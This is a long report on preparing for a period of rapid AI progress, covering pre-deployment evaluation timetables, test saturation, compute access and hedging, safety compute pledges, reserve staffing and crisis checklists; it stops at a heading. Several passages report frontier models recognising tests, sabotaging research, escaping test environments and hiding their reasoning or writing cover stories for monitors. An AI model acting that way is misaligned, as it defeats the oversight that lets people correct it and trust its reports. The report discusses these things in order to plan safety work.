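Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and on two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. Across six test environments, the model wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. METR, by comparison, had eleven weeks at Anthropic to study the pace of research.

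Three days is enough to run prepared tests, but hardly enough to investigate a surprise, build a better test and run it. Outside testers also need time to check the company's fixes for the problems they find. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

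### A 14-day timetable

The timetable below is illustrative. It assumes that the tests, compute and contracts with outside testers are ready, and that the model stays in a locked test environment throughout.

| Time | Work | Result that stops internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Freeze and label the final model; block it from all internal tools | Anyone has used it outside the test environment |
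| Hours 0–12 | Run 20 cases of every test on the new model and its predecessor; read the raw output | The predecessor's old scores don't reproduce, so no new score counts yet |
| Hours 12–48 | Run the full suite and an automated audit of about 2,000 conversations; give outside testers access; start training flawed copies | A confirmed attempt to sabotage work or disable monitoring |
| Days 3–4 | Auditors read the worst transcripts without knowing which come from flawed copies | Auditors miss a planted saboteur |
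| Days 5–6 | Run 10,000-case tests for rare behaviour; replay past internal tasks | Serious flags exceed the agreed limit |
| Days 7–9 | Trace failures through checkpoints and training data; write new tests | A new test reveals a serious failure that the suite missed |
| Days 10–11 | Repeat the main tests in more realistic settings | The model behaves well only when it seems to recognise a test |
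| Days 12–13 | Outside testers report; staff retest every fix on the final version | A fix fails, or nobody has had time to test it |
| Day 14 | Publish the report with predictions, results and broken tests | Any earlier stop remains unresolved |

The tests most likely to justify a stop come in the first 48 hours, because the pressure to start using the model grows every day. A stop means the model stays restricted while the team investigates, so a false alarm usually delays its use by days. Companies sometimes act on such test results, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

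Missing a saboteur counts as a stop, even though it reveals nothing bad about the new model, because an audit that misses one can't support a clean result. Outside testers work from day 2 to day 13 in this plan, roughly four times as long as Apollo had.

### How the tests fail

A new model can break old test code. It might format its requests to tools differently, or write answers so long that the program cuts them off. The dangerous case is when a run crashes before the model has done anything and the grader counts it as good behaviour. OpenAI published incorrect Astra scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a faulty configuration, and corrected them 19 days later, a delay longer than the whole timetable. Rerunning the tests on the previous model in the first 12 hours would catch many such errors, but not those that only the new model triggers.

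Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, and OpenAI replays real staff tasks for the same reason. Even in those replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but this filter can't catch awareness that the model never writes down. Bad behaviour also still matters when a model thinks it is being tested, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they did things they shouldn't have. Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

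A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum or minimum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason, and Astra has already reached 99.99% on a related one. Saturation also affects tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its usual safeguards, could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that would indicate a dangerous ability, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The team should decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. Counting it as a pass gives the company a reason to keep bad tests, so a better default is to count it as a failure until a replacement test is ready, and to start building the replacement once the *current* model scores above, say, 95%.

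Finally, good results can arrive too late. OpenAI restarted its paused training run on 28 August 2026, six days before it published Astra's system card. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the card on LessWrong, points out that the next model, 6.1, existed by then and that most of its training could take a week. If a successor takes a week to train, a 14-day report on its parent comes out a week after the successor is finished. The company could require the 48-hour results before the parent does any work on the successor, and the full report before anyone uses the successor.

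## Securing compute, model access and money for safety work

Apollo could test Astra only because OpenAI gave it access. Safety groups outside the companies will want far more access during the crunch period, when AI may be able to do much of their research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies may refuse to sell access to their best models, or may charge more than these groups can afford. More funding would help the groups pay a high price, but it wouldn't get them access to models the companies refuse to sell.

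### When companies won't sell

Cotra thinks a company might refuse access for commercial reasons. A company that is far ahead can release a model just good enough to beat its competitors' products and keep a much better one for its own research. It loses some revenue but protects its secrets and can use the better model to extend its lead. A company with rivals close behind and investors asking about quarterly earnings can't easily give up that revenue. Cotra therefore expected access to be fairly open at the start of the period, when she thought the leading companies would be within about a month of each other. She was much less sure what would follow, because accelerating growth turns small leads into large ones.

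Suppose two companies both follow the earlier path with *r* = 1.5, one a month behind the other. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its software is 1.4 times as good as the follower's. When it finishes its eighth, its software is about 4.5 times as good, although the follower is still a month behind. Similarly, if a company always releases its models three months after finishing them, the gap between its internal and public models will grow.

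By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Safety was one reason for the gap, as many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

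Neither company has published a figure for the gap, and Mills's sources are anonymous. The best public evidence is what the unreleased models have done in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The lead in mathematics is huge, but it could be much smaller in biodefence or policy design.

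An outside group needs to know why a company is refusing access to its model. A company that fears misuse might let a few vetted researchers use the model in a secure facility, but one protecting its lead has a reason to keep even them out, since they would learn how good the model is. Mills mentions a possible compromise in which companies offer the models' abilities through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Such products might suit a group designing vaccines but would be of little use to one that needs to study the model itself.

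### Access agreements

Safety groups can negotiate access early, while AI companies still want customers and goodwill. A useful agreement would cover unreleased models, because a promise of "the latest public model" may be worth little by the critical period. It would specify how soon after internal deployment begins the group gets access, how much it can use, at what price and under which security rules. Without a stated quantity, the company could keep its promise by supplying almost nothing. The company will also want the right to suspend access if the model proves dangerous. In return, the group could ask for a written reason and a review date.

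A group that bought its own chips would still need such an agreement because, as Cotra points out, it would have to get the newest models onto them. The developer would have to copy its weights to someone else's data centre while trying to protect them from the best state hackers. It would probably be more willing to reserve some of its own chips for the group. Without an agreement, the group could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these would probably be weaker than the best internal models.

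### When the price is too high

A company can use its chips to serve customers or to develop its next model. As AI research becomes more productive, the company gains more from using the chips itself, so outside buyers have to pay more for them. Cotra suggests hedging against this by holding assets that gain value when compute becomes more expensive, such as shares in Nvidia or other AI-related companies.

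Take a fund of 100 that could buy 100 units of compute today. If the price rises fourfold and the fund holds only cash, it can buy 25 units. If it had put half its money into assets that triple, it would have 50 in cash and 150 in assets, enough for 50 units. In general:

units bought = fund × (1 − h + h × a) / p

Here *h* is the share of the fund invested, *a* is the factor by which the assets grow in value, and *p* is the factor by which the price rises. The hedge doubles what the fund can buy compared with no hedge, but the fund still loses half its original purchasing power. To keep all of it with half the money invested, the assets would have to grow to seven times their initial value.

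Owning chips is a closer hedge. In Cotra's most extreme version, the funder owns chips, rents them to businesses until the crunch period and then uses them for safety work. A fund that can't run a data centre could pay in advance for reserved capacity. The table compares the options for a fund of 100, ignoring rental income, interest and fees.

| What happens | All cash | Half in AI stocks | Half in prepaid compute |
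|---|---|---|---|
| Compute price × 4, stocks × 3 | 25 units | 50 units | 62.5 units |
| Compute price × 4, stocks halve | 25 units | about 19 units | 62.5 units |
| Compute price steady, stocks halve | 100 units | 75 units | 100 units |
| Both halve | 200 units | 150 units | 150 units |

A more direct financial hedge may become available. In August, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. The Information then reported, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that the contracts would not have regulatory approval in time for that date. Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, reported that at the end of October the CFTC was still weighing its approach and had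 received more than 100 responses. Even if approved, a future based on a price index would pay the fund money but not guarantee it chips. 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货*, also points out that compute can't be stored like oil or gold because an idle hour on a chip is lost, so nobody can stockpile cheap hours in 2026 to use in 2027.

### What can go wrong with the hedge

The worst case for the stocks is the second row of the table, in which they fall while compute becomes scarce. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cause this, because Nvidia would have little to sell and existing chips would become more valuable. The stocks may also rise less than expected if their prices already reflect the boom. If the boom ends and AI stocks halve, the half-invested fund has 75 left. Compute will be cheaper, but the fund will still have to pay its human researchers the same salaries.

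Compute prices can change quickly. The cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). About two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A fund that had locked in October's prices for a year would have overpaid. Reserved capacity can also expire before the crunch period begins, so the contract should allow the fund to resell it.

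A funder that holds AI stocks also has a conflict of interest. It makes money when AI accelerates and loses money if a law slows AI down, yet it may be paying people to argue for that law. Critics could say that its warnings about powerful AI promote its own shares, or that it goes easy on companies it partly owns. This is a practical concern, since Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. The funder can publish its holdings and have an outside manager follow a written investment rule, with no contact with the grant staff. This separation would also keep the manager from trading on confidential news from grantees inside AI companies, which could be illegal.

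### Paying for AI labour

More than 80% of grant money at Cotra's then employer went to salaries. She said that in a few years most of it might need to go to API credits, which pay for use of a company's models, or to rented chips. Her employer already bought API credits for many grantees. She suggested tracking spending on credits and chips separately and checking whether its share was rising as fast as AI's usefulness. Grantees would keep testing which parts of their work AI could do. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, the funder might move money towards mathematical safety research.

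The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a donor hesitating for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra found this plausible and added that AI might be excellent at safety research but poor at judging grants. The funder's staff would then see little in their own work to convince them that it was time to spend heavily.

Funders could decide in advance how much to spend at each level of warning. For example, a funder might release 5% of its reserve at the Alert level described earlier and another 30% at the Crunch level, then release the rest only if the first projects produced work that experts found useful. A false alarm at the Alert level would then put 5% of the reserve at risk. The funder also needs a list of projects that could absorb the money and people who can check the results.

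There is some evidence that grantmakers can move quickly in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost, or feared losing, grants its foundation had promised them. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She couldn't examine any of them closely, which is tolerable for ordinary grants but less so for a single enormous one.

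### OpenAI's 20% promise

AI companies already have the chips and the best models, so how much safety work they do depends on what they are willing to divert from other uses. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this effort.

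*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. That August, the company said it was upholding the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across several teams.

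The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The promise was also based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and companies' compute grows fast. If OpenAI's total had tripled each year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the total by July 2025 and less than 1% by July 2026. Even a company that fully kept such a promise would be giving safety a tiny share of its compute by the crunch period.

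Sources also told Kahn that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources thought the shortages got worse after that, though one said they had existed from the start.

### Disclosures and proposals since then

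No company appears to have pledged a share of its AI labour to safety since Cotra pointed out the lack of such pledges in 2025. Anthropic has, however, published an estimate of how much compute it uses for safety. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The estimate covers only that week and does not commit Anthropic to any future share.

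The percentage also depends on whether it is a share of all compute or only of research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustrative example, research on things other than capabilities gets 4% of all compute, capabilities research gets 64% and customers get 19%. That 4% is about 6% of research compute, so a company could make its safety effort look about 50% larger by reporting the share of research compute instead.

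Larsen and Dean would then move compute out of capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls to 19% of compute, other research rises to 11% and customers get 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The shift could also ease Cotra's price problem, since outside safety groups are customers and would have more compute to buy.

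In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M, models shifting compute from customers to safety research instead. Doing this early lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions, without changing when capabilities arrive. These results depend on how much the extra research improves safety, which nobody has measured. The policy could make compute scarcer for outside safety groups unless the company exempted them.

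Gan also finds, more usefully for preparation, that committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work loses little in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, as much alignment research may. This overlap also makes "safety" hard to define in a pledge. Cotra raised the same difficulty about a law requiring companies to spend half their compute on safety. Such a law would need auditors with deep technical knowledge. She thought a private agreement between companies to spend the same share would probably run into antitrust law.

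*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute once a model reaches 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The writer concedes that a quarter is far too little. The trigger is also late, because the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that beats top experts at about 210, and a five-point gain used to correspond to one doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete. The trigger would also have to count unreleased models, or a company could postpone its obligation by delaying a release.

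Cotra prefers a gradual increase because large companies handle sudden jumps badly. A company that started at 6% of research compute and doubled the share every three months would reach 48% after nine months. The fast scenario with *r* = 1.5 would be over by then, so the company would have to start before the crunch period begins.

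## Surge staffing and reserve pools

More compute for safety research produces more results for people to check, but a safety team can't grow as quickly as its compute budget. *Surge staffing* means adding many people quickly for a limited time. A *reserve pool* makes this faster because its members are recruited, vetted and trained in advance, then do other work until they are called.

### Roles and delays

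| Role | Work in the crunch period | Main delays |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Write new tests when a model does something the old ones missed | Access agreements; learning the company's tools |
| Security engineers | Protect model weights; investigate attacks and escapes | Background checks; learning the network |
| Research checkers | Look for errors and sabotage in AI-written code and papers | Learning the codebase |
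| Officials who can read technical evidence | Tell ministers whether a company's claims hold up | Security clearance; civil-service hiring |
| Project managers | Divide the work into parts that others can do | Learning who can do what |

Planners of reserve pools can easily forget project managers. During the COVID pandemic, the group Epidemic Forecasting did research for legislators and international bodies. *Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022) reports that the group's main bottleneck was often a lack of project managers, particularly ones who could also do research.

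Government posts take the longest to fill. The US government took about 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023, and a new top-secret clearance took around eight months in 2025. If the crunch period lasts a year, an official who applies for clearance on the first day will spend two-thirds of it waiting.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work, experienced staff have to stop and teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. If each person has to talk to all the others, a team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 links, so growing from ten people to thirty raises the number of links from 45 to 435.

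Managers can avoid most of these communication links by dividing the team. Three groups of ten whose leaders talk to one another have only 138 links. This works only if the work can be divided too. Thirty people can read audit transcripts separately, but they may not be able to split up an investigation into why a model sabotaged a particular task.

Teaching is harder to avoid. Suppose a safety team takes on 20 recruits who need 10 weeks to become useful, and each takes up a quarter of an expert's time until then. Five experts then do nothing but teach for 10 weeks, which uses 50 person-weeks. In a 26-week window, the recruits work usefully for 16 weeks and add 320 person-weeks. In a 12-week window they add only 40, so the team would have done better without them. In general, recruits start to pay off when:

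length of window > training time × (1 + share of an expert's time)

The break-even point here is 12.5 weeks if a recruit's week is worth as much as an expert's, and 15 weeks if an expert's week is worth twice a recruit's.

Hiring also uses up part of the window. If a government starts recruiting on the first day of a 26-week window and takes 100 days, only about 12 weeks remain when the recruits arrive. It then gets 40 person-weeks of work from them, instead of the 320 it would get if they started on the first day. Reservists who could start at once and needed only a two-week refresher would add 200 person-weeks in those 12 weeks and take up 10 weeks of expert time.

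### Emergency grants after FTX

Cotra has worked on one surge that succeeded and another that may have backfired. In the first, she made about 50 emergency grants after FTX collapsed, or about eight a week. She was new to grantmaking, but she had worked for the funder since 2016 and already knew the field and her colleagues, so she needed little training. The grants were also mostly separate decisions that she could make by rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety.

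She later ran a $25 million programme to fund tests of AI agents, with several colleagues helping part-time. She told 80,000 Hours that she might have got through the grants faster alone. She partly blames her perfectionism as a new manager, and says her vision for the work was still vague. Extra people help most when they know the organisation and someone can explain the task quickly, so a safety team has reason to write its instructions before the crunch period.

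### Nurses who came back in 2020

In spring 2020, the UK opened a temporary register so former nurses could return to work during the pandemic. NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) reports the national scheme's results.

| Stage | People | Share of registered nurses in England |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, whole UK | 73,000 | – |
| Joined the register, whole UK | 14,251 | – |
| Joined, with an address in England | 11,834 | 100% |
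| Ready to work, details sent to employers | 3,490 | 29% |
| Employed through the scheme | 1,007 | 9% |

Other nurses contacted hospitals directly, so the total who returned was higher. But if an AI reserve lost people at the same rate, it would need about 235 names to put 20 evaluators to work.

Much of the loss came after people had volunteered. A contractor ran the checks centrally and took an average of 26.5 days after receiving a nurse's questionnaire to pass her details to an employer. The first wave peaked in April, so many hospitals got the names too late. The questionnaire also contained too little about skills and available shifts, so local staff had to screen people again. Nobody was clearly responsible for keeping in touch with the volunteers. One former consultant quoted in HSJ's *Almost 1,300 former NHS staff have returned to work* found it quick to re-register as a doctor,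 then filled in a form about his skills and never heard back.

Some national officials thought hospitals hired few returning nurses because demand had changed. Local managers disputed this and said they would have hired more if they had received better information.

Official figures can make such a scheme look more successful than it was. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* gives figures for all former clinicians up to July 2020: 15,245 had completed their checks, 8,755 had been "deployed" to acute services for employment, and 2,140 had been employed. In the nursing review, "deployed" meant only that employers had received a person's details. Anyone judging an AI reserve should therefore ask how many people have worked during a call-up or a practice exercise.

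Hospitals used people they already knew much more than strangers. NHS Professionals, an agency for temporary staff, had 7,153 people ready to work whom a hospital trust already knew and had approved, and they worked about 19 shifts each on average. The agency booked about 6 shifts each for another 3,001 people who were ready but unknown to any trust. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because the first group may also have been keener, and it included healthcare assistants as well as nurses.

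Hospitals got most of their extra staff by moving people they already employed. Eleven nursing directors told NHS England that they had moved up to a quarter of their staff, which supplied over 75% of the increase in registered nurses in COVID areas. These staff were available because hospitals had stopped non-urgent treatment. An AI company could similarly move capabilities researchers to safety work. These researchers have already passed its background checks and know its code, but they are free only if the company slows its other research. A pause in training, like OpenAI's in August, can therefore provide staff as well as time. The researchers would still need some training in safety work, since moving nurses to unfamiliar wards strained both the nurses and their supervisors.

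### Standing reserves

The US created the Medical Reserve Corps in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. Thousands of medical volunteers had turned up in New York, but organisers had no quick way to check their licences. The corps now has roughly 300,000 volunteers in several hundred local units, which check their licences and train them in advance.

Members of the US National Guard traditionally train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, and federal law protects their civilian jobs while they serve. Reserves that don't train can be much less dependable. In 2004 the army recalled about 4,000 former soldiers who still owed service but no longer trained, and more than 1,800 asked for exemptions or delays. The *New York Times* reported that of about 2,500 who were due at their bases by early November, 733 hadn't appeared. Most AI reservists would have no legal duty to come, although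 they wouldn't be going to war.

### ALERT and Sentinel

Technicalities and Kulveit proposed a reserve for global emergencies, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), in April 2022. Longtermists give great weight to the far future. Keeping a full-time team idle seemed wasteful, because the best candidates had other valuable work. ALERT would instead have 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work within two days. They would practise together for 7 to 14 days a year. A dormant organisation would keep its legal papers in order and some money in the bank so that it could hire people immediately. One employee would watch for trouble and activate the team when risk reached a defined level.

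By October 2022, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT) had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it lapsed before becoming established. The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes reviving the idea in Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, and the project became Sentinel. Sentinel never received ALERT's list of would-be reservists; ALERT contacted them itself. A reserve pool should belong to an organisation that will outlast its founder, with a written agreement on who inherits the list.

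Sentinel's emergency response team had nine members in 2024 and was looking for "capable strays", independent people who could change focus quickly, perhaps because they had no traditional job. Such people are easy to call up, but they are less likely to have a security clearance or know an AI company's systems. The team had a trial run when Iran attacked Israel. Sempere was much more confident that Sentinel could foresee a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than that it could do anything about it.

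rai and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, reported in November that they had put less effort into emergency response that year because money was short. They judged the old reserve team too limited and impossible to scale, and wanted to replace it with an alert system in which volunteers would list their skills when they signed up. The alert system would cost $130,000 for the first year, a head of emergency response $150,000 a year, three drills $45,000, and a fund that could pay out within 24 hours $100,000. None of the $425,000 total was funded at the time. Open sign-up would solve the recruitment problem, but the NHS also had plenty of names, and Sentinel would still have to check people's skills and keep in touch with them.

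The 90% target also assumes that reservists are free in an AI emergency. If two people are each 90% likely to be available, the chance that neither can come is 1% when their availability is independent, but the security engineers in a pool may all work for companies that need them in the same week. The NHS had a similar problem with 1,718 overseas-trained nurses on its temporary register. Only 723 of them were new to the health service, and reviewers couldn't tell whether some of those had left care homes that also needed them.

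### Government reserves and secondments

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that included plans for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of top experts from outside government (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The memorandum also calls for agencies to hire more technical AI staff (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). In September, Trump suggested an "AI Force" comparable to the Space Force, but Graham found few details about its mission or authority (*Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, 2026).

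Such experts would have to work quickly. In an executive order from the same June, the government asked developers to voluntarily give it certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Recruits who need 10 weeks of training would miss the whole period, so the new reserve can help only if its members have clearances and know the testing tools before a model arrives.

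The US government already has some ways to bring in outside staff temporarily. A "special government employee" can work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and non-profit organisations can lend staff to an agency for two years, extendable by two more, but commercial companies can't. In 2025 the army appointed four current or former executives of technology companies, including Meta and OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers. People from AI companies know the systems best, but an agency can't let them judge their employer's model or see a competitor's secrets.

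Reservists also need permanent colleagues to supervise them. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. By the earlier calculation, 20 newcomers take up five experts' time, so an agency with only four experts can't absorb them, however good they are.

### How to build a pool

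1. List the tasks each reservist would do in the first week, and find at least two people with different employers for each role. The NHS called for nurses in general, so it couldn't pick out those with intensive-care skills when hospitals needed them most.
2. Complete background checks, clearances, contracts and conflict-of-interest reviews in advance, and set dates for renewing them.
3. Pay each reservist a retainer and get the employer's written consent to release them. Congress extended the job protection that soldiers have to reservists of the federal disaster agency in 2022, and could do the same for an AI reserve.
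4. Bring everyone together for a week or two each year to practise on the real tools, and have one person contact them every few months. Tell permanent staff what to expect too, because some returning nurses quit when colleagues unaware of their situation gave them a full workload.
5. Write down who can call up the pool, on what evidence, for how long and with what shifts.

Suppose 40 experts each cost $6,000 a week. Two weeks of practice a year would cost $480,000, and annual retainers of $10,000 each would add $400,000. The total of $880,000 is about 7% of the cost of employing all 40 full-time.

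The call-up rule can follow the alert levels described earlier, with reservists starting work at the Crunch level. Since the industry has already reached at least the Alert level, members of any existing pool should already have been warned. An organisation that is only starting now doesn't have eight months for new clearances. It should begin with its own former employees and former officials whose clearances are still valid, since they need the least training and vetting.

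### How far AI agents can replace a surge

A company can start a thousand copies of an AI agent within minutes, with no hiring process, and every copy can read the notes that any other makes about the codebase. Agents can write test code, sort transcripts and search software for flaws. They can also answer newcomers' questions. If that cut training from 10 weeks to 4, the break-even window in the earlier example would fall from 12.5 weeks to 5.

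Cotra imagined that AI might let her funder's 45-person AI team do the work of 1,000 people. But if AI stayed poor at judging grants, as she feared, people would still have to catch its mistakes. Some jobs would stay with people even if agents did them well. A minister may want advice from someone who is accountable for it, and a company can't rely on a model's assessment of its own safety.

Checking could become a larger job as agents do more of the research. If they produce 1,000 reports a week and a person needs half a day to check each one, checking them all would take 100 full-time people. Ten people could check a random tenth, but if ten of the 1,000 contained sabotage, they would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Other AI models could read every report and flag suspicious ones for human review, though they might share the agents' blind spots.

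Short-staffed organisations may give up on human checks. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If a reserve pool has room for only a few people, those who can find faults in AI-written work should take priority over those who would produce more of it.

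## Making high-stakes decisions under time pressure

People who check AI-written research will sometimes find sabotage, and monitors will sometimes report that a model has escaped its test environment. Somebody will then have only hours or days to decide what to do, with incomplete evidence. Four such decisions are likely during the crunch period. The times and defaults in the table are illustrative.

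| Decision | What might force it | Time available | Default if nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | A model attacks an outside system or disables its monitoring | Minutes to hours | Pause the run and save a checkpoint |
| Withhold a model | Tests before release find more deception than in the last model | Days | Keep selling the older model |
| Tell the government | A model escapes, or somebody steals its weights | Hours to three days | Send a short notice and correct it later |
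| Hand work to an AI | AI could direct or check research faster than staff can | Days to weeks | Keep human approval |

Most of the defaults are easy to undo. A company can restart a paused run or release a withheld model next month, but it can't easily undo the work of an AI that has been rewriting its code for weeks. The company can't take back a notice to the government, but a mistaken one usually does little harm.

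### When to trust experienced judgment

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In about 80% of these decisions, the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and thought of an action that usually works, without comparing it with other options. They imagined carrying it out, and if they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or thought of another. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. It is fast because commanders consider only one option at a time, but they need to have seen many similar fires.

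Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how people misjudge risks, was much more sceptical of expert intuition than Klein. But in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation is regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence of being right. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions appears only under particular conditions.

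Decisions about frontier models usually meet neither condition. A chief executive might decide only a few times a year whether to withhold a model, and each model is unlike the last. Nobody finds out whether a withheld model would have done harm, and a company that releases a model without incident may only have been lucky.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. An AI company could be misled in a similar way if its models behave well only when they recognise a test, because each good result would make its testers more confident.

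Some narrower judgments meet the conditions. An engineer who has reviewed thousands of monitor alerts, and soon found out which were false, may be good at recognizing false ones, at least until a new model behaves differently. A company can therefore rely on experienced reviewers to sort alerts, but should ask its chief executive for written reasons before a release. Even Klein, interviewed with Kahneman for McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, treats a gut feeling as one piece of evidence that people should examine deliberately.

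Klein's remedy for overconfidence is the *premortem*. Before a group commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and they take turns reading out their reasons. Junior staff find it easier to voice doubts when the leader has asked them to look for faults. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a university's flu plan more than ordinary criticism did, but they didn't show that it led to better plans. A premortem takes perhaps 20 minutes, though, so it is worth trying when the deadline is a day or more away.

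### Crisis checklists

The evidence for checklists is stronger. In a trial published in 2013 by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrests and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists in a random half of its crises and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of key steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them.

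Checklists make a bigger difference when a patient needs every step. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* gives the example of malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics whose treatment requires seven steps. If teams missed steps independently at the trial's average rates, they would complete all seven about 65% of the time with a checklist and 16% without one.

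Other simulations have had mixed results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study on a surgical ward in which a written aid reduced omissions from 33% to 10%. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial in primary care, found no benefit except that patients with low blood sugar got enough treatment sooner. Staff struggled to connect the mask or turn on the supply in 10% of the oxygen emergencies, and used the adrenaline injector wrongly 76% of the time. Similarly, a checklist that tells a duty officer to halt a training run is of little use if she has never used the stop command.

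Staff also have to find the right checklist. In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, one team used the wrong checklist for 161 seconds. An AI company could reduce this risk by naming its checklists after what staff will see, such as "model has reached the internet", rather than after a diagnosis, such as "loss of control".

Doctors know the right steps for a cardiac arrest, but nobody has an equally reliable way to deal with a deceptive model. Staff can use a checklist to remember to save the logs, cut network access and call the board, but not to determine whether the model is safe to release.

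### Kennedy, Challenger and OpenAI's board

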